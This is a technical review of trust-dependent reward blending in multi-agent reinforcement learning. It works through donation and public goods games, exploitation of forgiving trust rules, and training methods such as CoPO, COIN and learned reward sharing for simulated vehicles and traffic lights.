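In a constructed example with no training, two agents repeatedly play the donation game, where helping lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Both use Trust-MARL's smoothing factor of 0.6 and trust threshold of 0.4, and each takes the action with the higher blended reward in the current round. An agent therefore helps only if its cooperation weight is above 1/4, which requires trust above 0.55.

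If both agents start with Trust-MARL's initial trust of 0.5, both defect in the first round. Trust drops to 0.2, then to 0.08, and neither agent ever helps, so they earn 0 per round. If both start at 0.6, both help, trust rises to 0.84 and then towards 1, and they keep helping, earning 2 per round.

Now suppose the agents trust each other fully, and agent i defects once by mistake.

| Round | Agent i's trust in j | Agent j's trust in i | Agent i | Agent j |
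|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | defects by mistake | helps |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | helps | defects |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.76 | defects | helps |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.30 | helps | defects |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.72 | defects | helps |

The agents keep taking turns defecting, and each earns an average of 1 per round instead of 2. Each agent copies its partner's last action because that action determines whether trust is high enough for helping. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat, and it is well known to handle mistakes poorly. A second mistake can restore cooperation or turn the alternation into lasting defection. If both agents make occasional random mistakes, they help only half the time in the long run, however rare the mistakes are.

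The same settings protect an agent well against a partner that always defects. An agent that starts at a trust of 0.6 helps once, loses 1 and then stops. With a fixed weight of 0.5, it would lose 1 every round.

### Forgiving mistakes without being exploited

A smaller smoothing factor prevents the alternation. At α = 0.1, one accidental defection lowers trust only from 1 to 0.9, so the partner keeps helping and trust recovers. But the partner would also keep helping after a deliberate defection. The table shows this trade-off for several values of α, with the threshold still at 0.4.

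| Smoothing factor α | Defections in a row that end help, from full trust | Helpful acts in a row that restore help, from zero trust | Largest share of rounds in which a partner can defect and still always receive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 8 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 60 | 80 | just under 45% |

The last column approaches 45% because average trust must stay above 0.55, and average trust equals the share of rounds in which the partner helps. At α = 0.1, a partner can defect in two rounds out of five if it spaces its defections well. It then earns 2.4 per round, compared with 2 from mutual help, while the agent that always helps earns 0.8.

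A slow trust estimate also makes it harder to escape mutual defection, because a single accidental helpful act is no longer enough to make the partner help in return.

Letting trust fall faster than it rises improves the trade-off. If trust falls at a rate of 0.3 and rises at 0.1, a fully trusted partner can still make one mistake without losing help, but over the long run it can defect in only about one round in eight. But frequent misreadings would then destroy trust between faithful partners.

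### A partner that looks ahead

So far, each agent has considered only the current round. Suppose that agent j is entirely selfish but cares about future rewards, while agent i uses the trust-dependent weight with α = 0.6. Helping lowers j's reward by 1 now, but i then helps j in the next round, which raises j's reward by 3. With a discount factor of γ, that gain is worth 3γ now, so j should help if γ exceeds 1/3.

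Agent j has less incentive to help when agent i is more forgiving. At α = 0.1, a patient j does better by defecting in 40% of rounds than by always helping. Partners who understand the rule can therefore exploit settings that suit honest partners who make mistakes.

The delay before a favour is returned also matters. Trust-MARL uses a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a favour with the same cost and benefit is worthwhile only if it is returned within 21 steps. If vehicles choose actions ten times a second, as often as they exchange messages, 21 steps last about two seconds, which is too short for most drivers to return a favour.

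A learning partner also needs a way to connect its behaviour with the help it gets later. Without information about trust, a policy might still learn that always helping is better than always defecting, but it could not detect when others trust it little or when it can safely defect. Pan and colleagues give each vehicle's policy a short history of its own movements, the relative positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and local traffic conditions. These inputs do not include trust, so a vehicle would have to infer from other vehicles' movements how much they trust it.

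Experiments with a related game support the idea that looking ahead matters. In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of Q-learners with purely self-interested rewards. The investor could hand over 1 unit, which the experimenters tripled. The trustee could return half of the 3 units or keep everything. The players swapped roles each round and could see both actions from the previous round.

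Investing and returning half became the dominant behaviour when the discount factor was high and the learning rate was low, so that players weighed both future rewards and long experience. At a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, investment first declined for about a hundred rounds. Investors then learned to avoid trustees who had just kept everything, which made keeping everything less profitable. Trustees began to return half, which encouraged more investment. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), later work extended this model to populations on a grid and to networks with reputation, where trust increased further.

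### Free-riders in a group

In a two-player game, an agent can punish a defector by withholding help. It may be unable to do so in a group, because one action can benefit everyone.

Suppose five agents play a public goods game that triples all contributions and divides them equally. An agent that contributes 1 loses 0.4 after getting back its own share, and gives every other agent 0.6. Four agents contribute and trust one another fully, while the fifth never contributes and has lost all their trust. If each contributor sets its cooperation weight from its average trust in the others, which is 0.75, the weight is 0.58. This is above the 0.4 needed to contribute, so all four keep contributing. The free-rider earns 2.4 per round and each contributor earns 1.4.

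The free-rider loses nothing by being distrusted here. If it started contributing, it would earn 0.4 less in that round, and the others were already contributing, so it has no reason to change even when it considers future rewards.

With a second free-rider, each remaining contributor's average trust falls to 0.5 and its weight to 0.17. All three then stop contributing, even though none of them had defected. If each agent had a separate weight for each neighbour, the three contributors would still put enough weight on one another to keep contributing. They would earn 0.8 each, while the free-riders would earn 1.8 each. To exclude the free-riders, the agents would need a way to withhold the benefit from particular individuals or to punish them directly.

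### A reason to distrust neighbours who are doing badly

A learning agent can also try to change its own trust estimates. Rewriting the blend shows why this might pay:

R_i = r_i + λ_i (C_i − r_i)

When neighbours earn less than agent i does, C_i − r_i is negative, so a smaller weight gives agent i a higher blended reward even if nobody is better off. The agent therefore has an incentive to distrust worse-off neighbours, who often most need help.

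In Trust-MARL, a highway vehicle at the desired speed has a speed penalty of 0, while a neighbour entering from the ramp has a speed penalty of 7.8. If we ignore the other penalties, the highway vehicle's blended reward depends on its trust in that neighbour as follows.

| Trust in the ramp vehicle | Cooperation weight | Blended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | −1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | −5.2 |

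From the starting trust of 0.5, a helpful act by the ramp vehicle would lower the highway vehicle's blended reward by 3.9, and an unhelpful one would raise it by 1.3. The highway vehicle might learn to drive where the neighbour is likely to get in its way, because the neighbour's acts would then count as unhelpful. When neighbours receive higher rewards than the agent, the agent instead benefits from trusting them too much.

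Whether a learner finds this strategy depends on how much its actions affect its trust estimates. The designer can remove the incentive by holding the cooperation weight at its current value when calculating the future rewards that follow from an action, so that changing trust does not affect the action's value. Measuring each agent's reward relative to its own usual level would also help, because trusting a neighbour that always does badly would no longer lower the learner's blended reward. However, the incentive would return whenever the neighbour did worse than usual.

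### Earning trust cheaply and spending it

Trust-MARL records only whether an act helped, not how much. A partner can therefore earn trust with small favours and use it to gain large ones. Suppose that small rounds, where helping has a cost of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.3, alternate with large rounds, where the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3. A selfish partner helps in the small rounds and defects in the large ones. With α = 0.6, its small favour raises trust enough for agent i to help in the next large round.

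Over each pair of rounds, the partner gives up 0.1 and receives 3, for a gain of 2.9, compared with 2.2 from mutual help. Agent i gives up 1 and receives 0.3, for a loss of 0.7. Agent i would do better to defect throughout.

Weighting each act by its size would largely prevent this, because small favours would then earn little trust. But the size has to reflect what was at stake. If the agent measures only the benefits it receives, refusing a large favour might look the same as having none to offer. An agent can also exploit trust in the final round, when it has nothing more to gain from being trusted. On a highway, most meetings are short and may never recur, so vehicles are often close to their final round with each other.

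Pant and Yu tested late defection in the 20 environments of Coopetition-Gym. They had all agents contribute half of what they could, then made one agent switch abruptly to defection at various points from halfway through the episode to almost the end. In 504 tests, that agent never gained while its partners lost. When the agent instead reduced its contribution gradually over the last fifth of the episode, it gained at its partners' expense in 6 of the 20 environments, but by at most 0.41%.

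These results depend on the environments' payoffs, because the partners followed fixed actions rather than trained policies. In the donation game, an agent that defects in the last round always gains 1 while its partner loses 3. Pant and Yu's tests therefore show that a designer can build penalties for late defection into an environment, but a trust-dependent weight does not supply them by itself.

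### When help goes only one way

Trust measures how agent j affects agent i, whereas the cooperation weight influences how agent i treats agent j. These can be very different on a road, where a following car must react when the leading car brakes, but the follower's driving has little effect on the leader.

If the leader uses the published rule, it treats every act that does not help it as unhelpful. The follower has few ways to help, so after one observation the leader's trust in it falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the leader gives the follower's reward zero weight. The leader then has no incentive to brake gently for the follower. If the leader drives smoothly, however, the follower's trust in it may reach 0.92. The follower would then give the leader's reward 87% of the weight in its blended reward, even though it can barely influence that reward. This adds noise to the follower's training but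 little useful signal.

Merging has the same structure. A highway vehicle can help a ramp vehicle by opening a gap, but the ramp vehicle can rarely help the highway vehicle first. If the highway vehicle must trust the ramp vehicle before cooperating, it has no reason to make room, even though that is the cooperation Pan and colleagues want to encourage.

Skipping updates for acts that don't affect the observer would keep trust at 0.5. If the ramp vehicle were its only neighbour, the highway vehicle would then give up at most 0.2 of its own reward to raise the ramp vehicle's reward by 1. It might be better to base trust on how a vehicle treats everyone it meets. The grid agents of Zhao and colleagues use such a public reputation. A vehicle that makes room for others could then receive help from vehicles it has never helped. But this system needs persistent identities and a reliable way to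 share reputations, and a vehicle that rarely has a chance to help would still look no better than a selfish one.

An agent could also choose whose rewards to include based on influence, as Tang and colleagues propose, and weight those rewards by reputation. The leader would then include the follower's reward because the leader can affect the follower, while the follower would leave out the leader's reward.

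### Kindness in economic models

Economists have long modelled people whose concern for others depends on how those others behave. In his 1993 paper *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Matthew Rabin defines kindness by comparing what a player gives another with the midpoint of what it could reasonably have given. A player's utility is then its own material payoff plus the following term:

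partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

In Rabin's fairness model, helping in the donation game has a kindness of 1/2 and defecting a kindness of −1/2, whatever the cost and benefit. If the partner is kind, helping in return therefore adds 1/2 to a player's utility compared with defecting, before subtracting the cost of helping. Mutual help is an equilibrium only if that cost is at most 1/2, so with a cost of 1, players defect even when they expect their partner to help. Fairness matters less in this model as the stakes rise, whereas multiplying all the rewards in a blend by ten doesn't change which action a player prefers.

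In Rabin's model, players also gain from being unkind to someone who is unkind to them, and will give up a little of their own payoff to do it. The cut-off at zero in Trust-MARL rules this out, so a distrusted vehicle loses only the help it would have received.

David Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, from 1998, is closer to a trust-weighted blend. Each player adds the other's payoff to its own with the weight

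(a_i + k a_j) / (1 + k)

where a_i and a_j are the two players' altruism, each between −1 and 1, and k is how much the other's altruism matters, from 0 to 1. In the donation game, helping requires a weight above 1/3, which is equivalent to a cooperation weight of 1/4. If a_i is 0.4 and k is 0.5, player i has a weight of 0.4 on an equally altruistic partner and helps. Against a selfish partner with an altruism of 0, the weight is 0.27 and player i defects.

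Levine's weight always stays below 1, so nobody values another person's payoff more than their own, whereas Trust-MARL allows this once trust exceeds 0.7. Altruism in Levine's model is a lasting trait that players try to infer from actions. Trust in the blend instead depends on how the partner is currently treating the agent, which in turn depends on the partner's trust in the agent. Because of this feedback, the two agents in the illustration can end up in lasting cooperation or lasting defection, depending on where they start. Levine's players should be less prone to such feedback, since one player's defection does not change the other's underlying altruism.

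### Trust that steers actions and leaves rewards alone

Emergent Trust Learning, the method in *In Trust We Survive*, uses trust without blending rewards. Each agent's trust changes by

a × support − b × dissatisfaction + g × (long-run trust − current trust)

and stays between −1 and 1. Support measures how favourable the latest outcome was, for example how much food was left, and dissatisfaction measures harm or unfairness. The constants a, b and g set the strength of each term. The last term pulls trust back towards its long-run level, so one bad outcome has a limited effect.

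If trust is above 0.5 and the situation looks stable, the agent mostly follows its learned cooperative behaviour. Otherwise it explores more. It also raises its exploration rate when trust fluctuates a lot. Because trust does not enter the reward, distrusting a struggling neighbour does not directly increase the agent's score.

The main test was a tower with four floors and one agent on each. A platform carrying four units of food starts at the top and moves down, and each agent can take zero, one or two units. Agents receive a reward for eating and a penalty of 1 for starving. If the top two agents take two units each, nothing is left for the others. Agents can affect only those below them, but they move to random floors after every round, so an agent that takes too much at the top may later go hungry at the bottom. Trust refers to an agent's general situation rather than to a particular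 neighbour, which avoids the problem of one-way influence.

Emergent Trust Learning kept the success rate above 90%, while ordinary Q-learning and Monte Carlo agents failed to cooperate reliably. This comparison does not isolate the effect of trust, because the trust-based agents also had two kinds of memory and an adaptive exploration rate, whereas the ordinary agents acted at random 10% of the time. Even if the ordinary agents had learned to take one unit each, their random actions would leave the bottom agent without food in about one round in ten.

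The success rate was also high from the start of training, which suggests that the starting settings already favoured cooperation. In a more informative second test, the researchers forced every agent to take two units for the first 200 episodes, and success stayed near zero. Once the agents could choose for themselves, success climbed back above 90% after about 3,000 episodes. Agents can therefore recover from a bad start, but far too slowly if they meet only briefly.

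An agent using Emergent Trust Learning also played 500-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, unconditional defection, and an opponent that cooperated at first, then defected to exploit the trust it had gained. The agent had the highest success rate in the tournament. It lost some early rounds to defectors, then cooperated less as bad outcomes accumulated.

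The tournament counted a game as a success if a player averaged more than 2.5 per round. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual defection 1, so a game could count as a success after 376 rounds of cooperation even if both players defected for the rest. The result shows that the method performs well against a mixed group of opponents, but not how much reward it loses to a well-timed betrayal. It also provides little evidence about performance against learning opponents, which could adapt to the method's trust rule.

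### Learning when trust changes the payoffs

In Coopetition-Gym, the weights on partners' payoffs are fixed, and trust changes the payoffs instead. In one of its five trust environments, two agents decide at each of 100 steps how much of an endowment to contribute. Their contributions raise or lower trust, and the episode ends early if trust collapses completely. In another, the agents must rebuild trust to 90% of its maximum after a crisis.

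Pant and Yu compared agents that learn independently with methods that use information about all agents during training. In the trust environments, the best independent method earned 7.7% more than the best centralised one, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 13.1%. In environments with fixed relationships and no trust, the best centralised method earned 4.8% more than the best independent one. They suggest that a centralised value estimate becomes less useful when agents keep changing the relationships it is meant to predict. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it because the two groups of environments also differ in other ways.

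The choice of learning algorithm mattered much more than this difference between the best methods. In the trust environments, the average returns included the following:

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Best independent learner | 65,368 |
| Best centralised learner | 60,792 |
| Tit-for-tat, without learning | 44,762 |
| Random actions | 32,418 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 28,990 |
| Self-play PPO | 17,510 |

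Some trained agents did worse than agents acting at random, even though their reward included a share of their partners' payoffs. Giving weight to others' payoffs therefore does not guarantee that an agent will learn to cooperate when trust takes many steps to build and few to lose.

Pant and Yu also compared each algorithm's return with and without the partners' payoffs in its reward. Including them accounted for a median of 24% of the return in trust environments, compared with 60% in environments based on collective action. These percentages are hard to interpret as gains from cooperation, because adding a partner's payoff raises the return even if nobody changes their behaviour. With two equally successful agents and a weight of 0.5 on the partner, the addition alone would account for 33% of the return.

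In five of the 287 combinations of algorithm and environment, agents had a lower return when the reward included their partners' payoffs, even though this extra term would normally increase the return. All five were in trust environments. These cases show that adding concern for others can make learning worse.

Pant and Yu also point out that an agent with a fixed positive weight on its partner's payoff can still benefit from harming that partner. This happens whenever the agent's own gain exceeds the weight times the partner's loss. Their Sony agent puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff, so a gain of 1 is worthwhile as long as Samsung loses less than 1.16. If trust reduced that weight to 0.2, the same gain would be worthwhile as long as Samsung lost less than 5. Lowering the weight on a defector's payoff therefore makes harming it more attractive, even without explicit spite.

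### Why groups may end in full trust or none

The two lasting outcomes in the donation game have a counterpart in larger groups. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning in the all-or-nothing public goods game on networks* (Meylahn, 2024) studies agents that estimate how likely others are to contribute. They update this estimate with the same exponential average as Trust-MARL, except that each update uses the share of contributors in the group. The agents are selfish and consider only the current round, so there is no blended reward.

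In each round, an agent chooses between defecting, which guarantees a payoff of 1, and contributing. A contributor receives a private reward, which varies randomly from round to round, if everyone in its group contributes, and 0 if anyone defects. If an agent in a group of k believes that each other member will contribute with probability x, it expects all of them to contribute with probability x^(k−1). It contributes if this probability times its private reward is at least 1.

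Meylahn proved that, under mild conditions on the random rewards, a connected network eventually settles with probability 1 into a state where either everyone trusts everyone or nobody trusts anyone. The group can reach either state by chance and then stay there permanently, because agents with full trust always contribute and agents with no trust always defect. That assumption would fail if agents kept making mistakes, which also disrupt lasting cooperation between the two agents in the donation game.

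Group size strongly affected whether the simulations ended in contribution or defection. Meylahn placed 50 agents on a ring and ran 500 simulations for each number of neighbours. Every run ended in full contribution when agents had two neighbours, and in full defection when they had six or eight. With four, the runs split almost evenly between the two outcomes. An agent contributes with probability x^((k−1)/4), where x is its belief that others will contribute and k−1 is its number of neighbours. With four neighbours, this probability equals x, so trust tends neither to rise nor to fall. Agents with fewer neighbours contribute more often than others expect, which builds trust, while those with more contribute less often, which destroys it.

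Irregular networks could stay divided between high and low trust for millions of rounds. Meylahn scattered 50 agents at random over a square and connected those within a set distance of each other. At the shortest distance, 48% of runs reached full contribution and the rest had not settled after ten million rounds. At twice that distance, 99.4% of runs ended in full defection. In the unsettled runs, trust was high where agents had few neighbours and low where they had many.

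The all-or-nothing rule makes large groups especially fragile, since one defector destroys the benefit for everyone. Group size should matter less in a game where each contribution helps on its own. But the simulations show that equally selfish agents with identical trust rules can develop very different levels of trust simply because some have more neighbours.

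## How policies are trained on a blended reward

Training on a blended reward follows the usual reinforcement learning cycle, with a few extra calculations in each round. The blend makes learning harder because the weight on neighbours' rewards keeps changing and those rewards depend on many things the agent did not cause.

### One round of training

With a policy-gradient method such as PPO, a round has four steps.

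1. All agents follow their current policies for a fixed number of time steps and record their observations, actions and rewards.
2. For each recorded step, the program takes r_i, averages the neighbours' rewards into C_i, and calculates λ_i from agent i's trust at that moment.
3. It estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average expectation in that state.
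4. It makes actions with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. PPO limits how far the probabilities can move in one round, and then discards the records.

The third step needs a value function, a learned prediction of the discounted future reward from each state. The simplest estimate of the advantage is

A = reward + γ × (value of next state) − (value of current state)

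Suppose vehicle i brakes to let a neighbour merge, and γ is 0.95.

| Source of reward | Reward | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle i | −1.5 | −10 | −10 | −1 |
| Neighbours' average | −2 | −24 | −20 | 3 |

The blended advantage is 4λ_i − 1, as in the donation game with cost 1 and benefit 3. Under Trust-MARL's rule, a trust of 0.5 gives a blended advantage of −0.33, so the update makes braking less likely, while a trust of 0.8 gives 1.67 and makes it more likely.

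### When the policy cannot see trust

The road may look the same in both cases. If the observation doesn't include trust, the policy cannot treat the two cases differently and learns from their average. Suppose half of the neighbours have a weight of 0 and the other half a weight of 0.67. Braking then has an average advantage of 0.33, so the vehicle learns to brake for everyone, including neighbours it distrusts. It behaves as if its weight were fixed at 0.33 and loses its protection against defectors. A record of neighbours' recent behaviour could partly make up for this, but including trust in the observation is simpler.

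The value function needs trust as an input too. In the example, a single value function for the blended reward should predict −10 at a weight of 0 and −19.3 at 0.67. Without that input, it would predict about −14.7 in both cases. The error of 4.7 is larger than the effect of braking and adds noise to every estimate.

Some designs that don't use trust give policies this kind of information. *A Two-stage Based Social Preference Recognition in Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving System* (2023) describes a driving policy trained with access to other vehicles' true social weights, which stay constant within an episode. A second policy learns to estimate those weights.

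Changing weights also cause problems for methods that learn repeatedly from stored experience, as many versions of Q-learning do. In the donation game, helping a defector gives a blended reward of 1.67 at a weight of 0.67 but −1 at a weight of 0. If the weight falls from 0.67 to 0, a learner that replays a record stored at the old weight still gets 1.67 for helping a partner it no longer trusts.

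One solution is to store r_i and the neighbours' rewards separately and blend them again with the current weight. Another is to include the trust value in the stored observation, because 1.67 is still the right reward for the recorded level of trust. With either solution, old records still reflect how neighbours reacted before their policies changed. PPO largely avoids this problem by discarding its records after each round.

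### Blending advantages instead of rewards

An agent can also learn two value functions, one for its own reward and one for its neighbours' average, and blend the two advantages:

A_i = (1 − λ_i) × own advantage + λ_i × neighbours' advantage

Blending the advantages instead of the rewards means that neither value function has to predict a blend whose weights keep changing. If λ_i is constant and the value functions are accurate, the two methods give the same result. If λ_i changes, they differ, because blending the advantages applies the current weight to all the rewards that follow an action. This removes the incentive to distrust worse-off neighbours.

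Many PPO implementations rescale advantages to a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling the agent's own advantages and its neighbours' average advantages separately before blending can change the effective cooperation weight. For example, if their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, rescaling makes the neighbours' part four times as large relative to the agent's own, so a nominal weight of 0.2 acts like 0.5. Rescaling only the blended advantage avoids this.

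### Noise from neighbours' rewards

Suppose braking raises one neighbour's reward by 3, and each neighbour's reward also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 2, for reasons that agent i cannot influence. With a single neighbour, C_i rises by 3 against noise of 2. With ten neighbours, it rises by 0.3 against noise of 0.63, so the agent needs about ten times as many samples to detect the effect equally well. A good value function removes only the predictable part of this noise.

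In *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, Zhao and Li (2026) analyse which agents' rewards should count when the goal is to raise the team's total. They prove that leaving out an agent whose reward depends on agent i's action biases the update, while including an unaffected agent only adds noise. This supports choosing neighbours by influence, as Tang and colleagues do.

The clearest experiment is a one-way dilemma with 20 agents on a ring. Each agent can take an action that benefits itself but harms the next two agents, and it bears none of that harm. When agents learned only from their own advantages, the team's return was −159. When they also counted their immediate neighbours' rewards, it was +158. In three other games, where agents bore some of the consequences of their own actions, including neighbours' rewards changed the return little or slightly lowered it.

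The neighbours' rewards had a fixed weight in this experiment. A trust-dependent weight might well have failed, because the agents that agent i can harm cannot affect it in return, so it would have no evidence for trusting them.

Zhao and Li also trained 196 simulated traffic lights, with three runs per setting.

| Rewards in each light's advantage | Team return | Average queue |
|---|---|---|
| Own only | 1,653 | 6.8 |
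| Own and adjacent lights | 1,664 | 6.7 |
| Own and lights up to two junctions away | 1,664 | 6.5 |
| All 196 lights | 1,068 | 15.6 |

Including nearby lights helped only slightly, probably because a light's own queue already reflects most of the effects of its decisions. Including all the lights prevented learning.

PPO scales each update by the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, and some methods also bring neighbours into the update by multiplying these ratios across agents. According to Zhao and Li, the product adds no information that summing rewards could not provide, and its noise can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Training the 196 lights with a product of all their ratios also failed. A blend should therefore combine agents' rewards or advantages but keep each agent's probability ratio separate.

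### Learning the weight from total reward

*Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) presented Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), which uses both separate value functions and a learned weight. CoPO calculates the neighbours' reward as the unweighted average of rewards within 10 m, and it blends advantages using an angle, where 0° is selfish. Each vehicle draws its angle from a bell curve when it enters the road and keeps it until it leaves. The centre of the curve starts at 0°, and training adjusts both the centre and the spread.

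The adjustment uses a meta-gradient, a gradient with respect to a setting of the learning process instead of the policy. The program works out how a slightly larger angle would change the policy update. In the braking example, a larger angle would make braking more likely, because the neighbours' advantage is higher than the vehicle's own. A third value function, for the average reward of all vehicles, helps estimate whether that change would benefit the vehicles overall. If it would, the program increases the angle. During training, the average angle gradually rose and the angles varied less.

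Peng and colleagues tested CoPO in five traffic scenes in the MetaDrive simulator, with 10 to 40 vehicles at the start and no human drivers. All vehicles shared one policy, which controlled steering and acceleration. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that reached their destinations, averaged over eight random seeds.

| Training signal | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking Lot |
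|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Neighbours' reward only | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| Fixed narrow spread around selfishness | 62.4 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 59.1 |
| Learned weight (CoPO) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |
| Average reward of all vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learned weight did best in every scene, but it beat training on own reward alone by a large margin only at the Intersection, which has no traffic lights. Vehicles meant to learn only from their neighbours' rewards almost always failed in the Parking Lot. These vehicles may have learned partly from their own rewards, because the published formula, taken literally, counts each vehicle among its own neighbours within 10 m.

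With the fixed spread, success was about 10 points higher at the Intersection and 22 points lower at the Tollgate than with the policy's own reward, even though the spread's weights average zero and the policy should learn roughly the same thing in both cases. Some of the differences in the table must therefore come from training details that have little to do with altruism, so the 18.5-point gain at the Intersection does not isolate the effect of cooperation.

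In another test, simple rule-based drivers replaced some of the trained vehicles. With three quarters replaced, the success rate at the Intersection was 82% for CoPO and 54% for own-reward training. In the Parking Lot, it was 39% for CoPO and 50% for own-reward training, so CoPO's robustness to unfamiliar drivers depended on the scene.

A CoPO vehicle keeps the same angle whether its neighbours make room or cut in, so its weight is not based on trust. Peng and colleagues decided against a network that would choose a new weight at every step, arguing that it would add "huge noise" to the objective. They report no experiment on this, but the concern also applies to a weight based on trust, which can change at every step.

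### Later tests of CoPO

*COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested CoPO in three of the scenes and also tested agents that learned with TD3, a method that reuses stored experience.

| Method | Intersection | Roundabout | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward, PPO | 70.0 | 67.0 | 71.5 |
| CoPO, based on PPO | 75.2 | 69.0 | 70.6 |
| Own reward, TD3 | 72.7 | 81.1 | 87.9 |
| COIN, based on TD3 | 88.8 | 90.7 | 96.3 |

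CoPO's advantage over own-reward PPO was much smaller here and disappeared at the Bottleneck. Switching to TD3 without altruism helped far more in two of the three scenes. Comparing a blend with a selfish learner therefore means little unless both use the same learning method.

COIN stores each vehicle's own reward and the average reward of all vehicles separately, and estimates a value for each. Its policy maximises the sum of the two estimates with equal, fixed weights. The average reward may therefore be useful alongside each vehicle's own reward, even though no vehicles succeeded in CoPO's tests when trained on the average alone. However, COIN also has a more elaborate network for modelling interactions.

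COIN subtracts a counterfactual baseline to reduce noise from other vehicles. The baseline estimates the average reward without using the vehicle's own action. In PPO, subtracting such a baseline makes updates less noisy. But COIN's policy update follows the slope of the value estimate with respect to the action, and subtracting the baseline leaves that slope unchanged because the baseline doesn't depend on the action. Any benefit must be indirect, perhaps through network layers that the baseline shares with the value estimate.

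### Agents that learn how much to share

A separate policy can choose the weight. In *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (2024), one policy selects an agent's social angle, which sets the weight, and another selects its moves. The angle policy learns from the combined reward of the agent and one chosen partner.

In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021), each agent's high-level policy divides the agent's reward between itself and its neighbours at every time step. The high-level policy learns to maximise the group's total reward, while a low-level policy chooses actions to maximise the agent's reward after sharing. The low-level policy takes as input the shares that neighbours are passing to the agent, so it can respond when they change.

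The first test was a corridor with one goal in the middle and one at each end. Two agents started on either side of the middle. If both went for the middle goal, only one could get it. Selfish learners settled on this outcome and earned an average reward of about 0.5. Agents that learned to share soon went to separate ends and earned close to the maximum of 1.

In the second test, 20 agents looked for food on a grid. Eating earned an agent a reward of 1, while attacking another agent earned 2 but reduced the victim's reward by 4. The third test used traffic lights, first on an artificial grid of 36 junctions and then on a map of 33 junctions in Shenzhen with real traffic flows. The low-level learner was the same in all three columns.

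| Test | No sharing | Fixed shares | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food: average reward per step | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Artificial grid: red lights per vehicle per junction | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Shenzhen: red lights per vehicle per junction | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 |

Learned shares did best each time, and fixed shares did little better than no sharing. On the artificial grid, most traffic lights kept less of their own reward during the two busy periods, and kept the least during the busier of the two.

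These results are evidence that weights can change at every step. They are weaker evidence about trust, because every high-level policy was trained to maximise the group's total reward. Yi and colleagues did not include agents that refused to share or took advantage of agents that shared.

### Mixing reputation with payoff

Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, use a formula that resembles the blend:

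(1 − β) × own payoff + β × own reputation

Both parts range from 0 to 1. Reputation rises by 0.01 when the agent cooperates and falls by 0.01 when it defects. The second term therefore rewards the agent for its own past cooperation and does not include its neighbours' rewards. Agents on a grid played a mild Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours, in which defecting against a cooperator typically earned 2% or 5% more than mutual cooperation.

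Cooperation generally increased with β, but this benefit vanished when the learning rate was close to zero, because the agents' value estimates barely changed and reputation could not influence their choices. The benefit also vanished when the discount factor was close to 1. Du and colleagues suggest that expectations about the distant future then obscured the immediate advantage of a good reputation.

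The second explanation is incomplete. A good reputation lasts, so it should matter more to an agent that values the future. The highest discount factor in the grid snapshots was exactly 1. At that value, the total future reward in an endless game is not finite and the estimates cannot converge.

The agents also could not observe their own reputation, only their last action. At β = 0.5, a reputation of 0.9 instead of 0.2 raises the signal by 0.35, whatever the agent does next. Defecting against four cooperators raises the payoff part by only about 0.02, even in the 5% version of the game. The agents therefore had to detect a small difference between actions amid much larger changes they could not observe. A policy that does not take trust as an input has the same problem.

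### When the scale of rewards changes

Rewards can also change because a sensor wears out or a designer revises the reward function. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) studies this problem in systems where agents reward or penalise one another.

MATE, an earlier method, uses tokens of fixed value. Suppose two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator receives −3. A token worth 1 is enough to support cooperation in this game, but it must be worth 10 if all rewards become ten times larger.

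Altmann and colleagues propose an alternative, DRIVE, that uses differences in reward. An agent whose latest outcome was at least as good as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and these differences adjust both sides' rewards. In the donation game, a persistent defector reports a reward of 3 to a helper whose average reward is −1. The difference of −4 lowers the defector's reward to −1 and raises the helper's to 3.

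The two agents have swapped rewards, as they would in a blend with a cooperation weight of 1. DRIVE therefore has the same weakness, because it can encourage an agent to give up a reward of 5 so that the other agent gains 3.

Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in games with 2 to 12 agents while rewards grew, shrank, jumped or oscillated. DRIVE maintained cooperation, except for brief dips when oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE performed about as well when rewards stayed the same, but its cooperation deteriorated in most of the tests where they changed.

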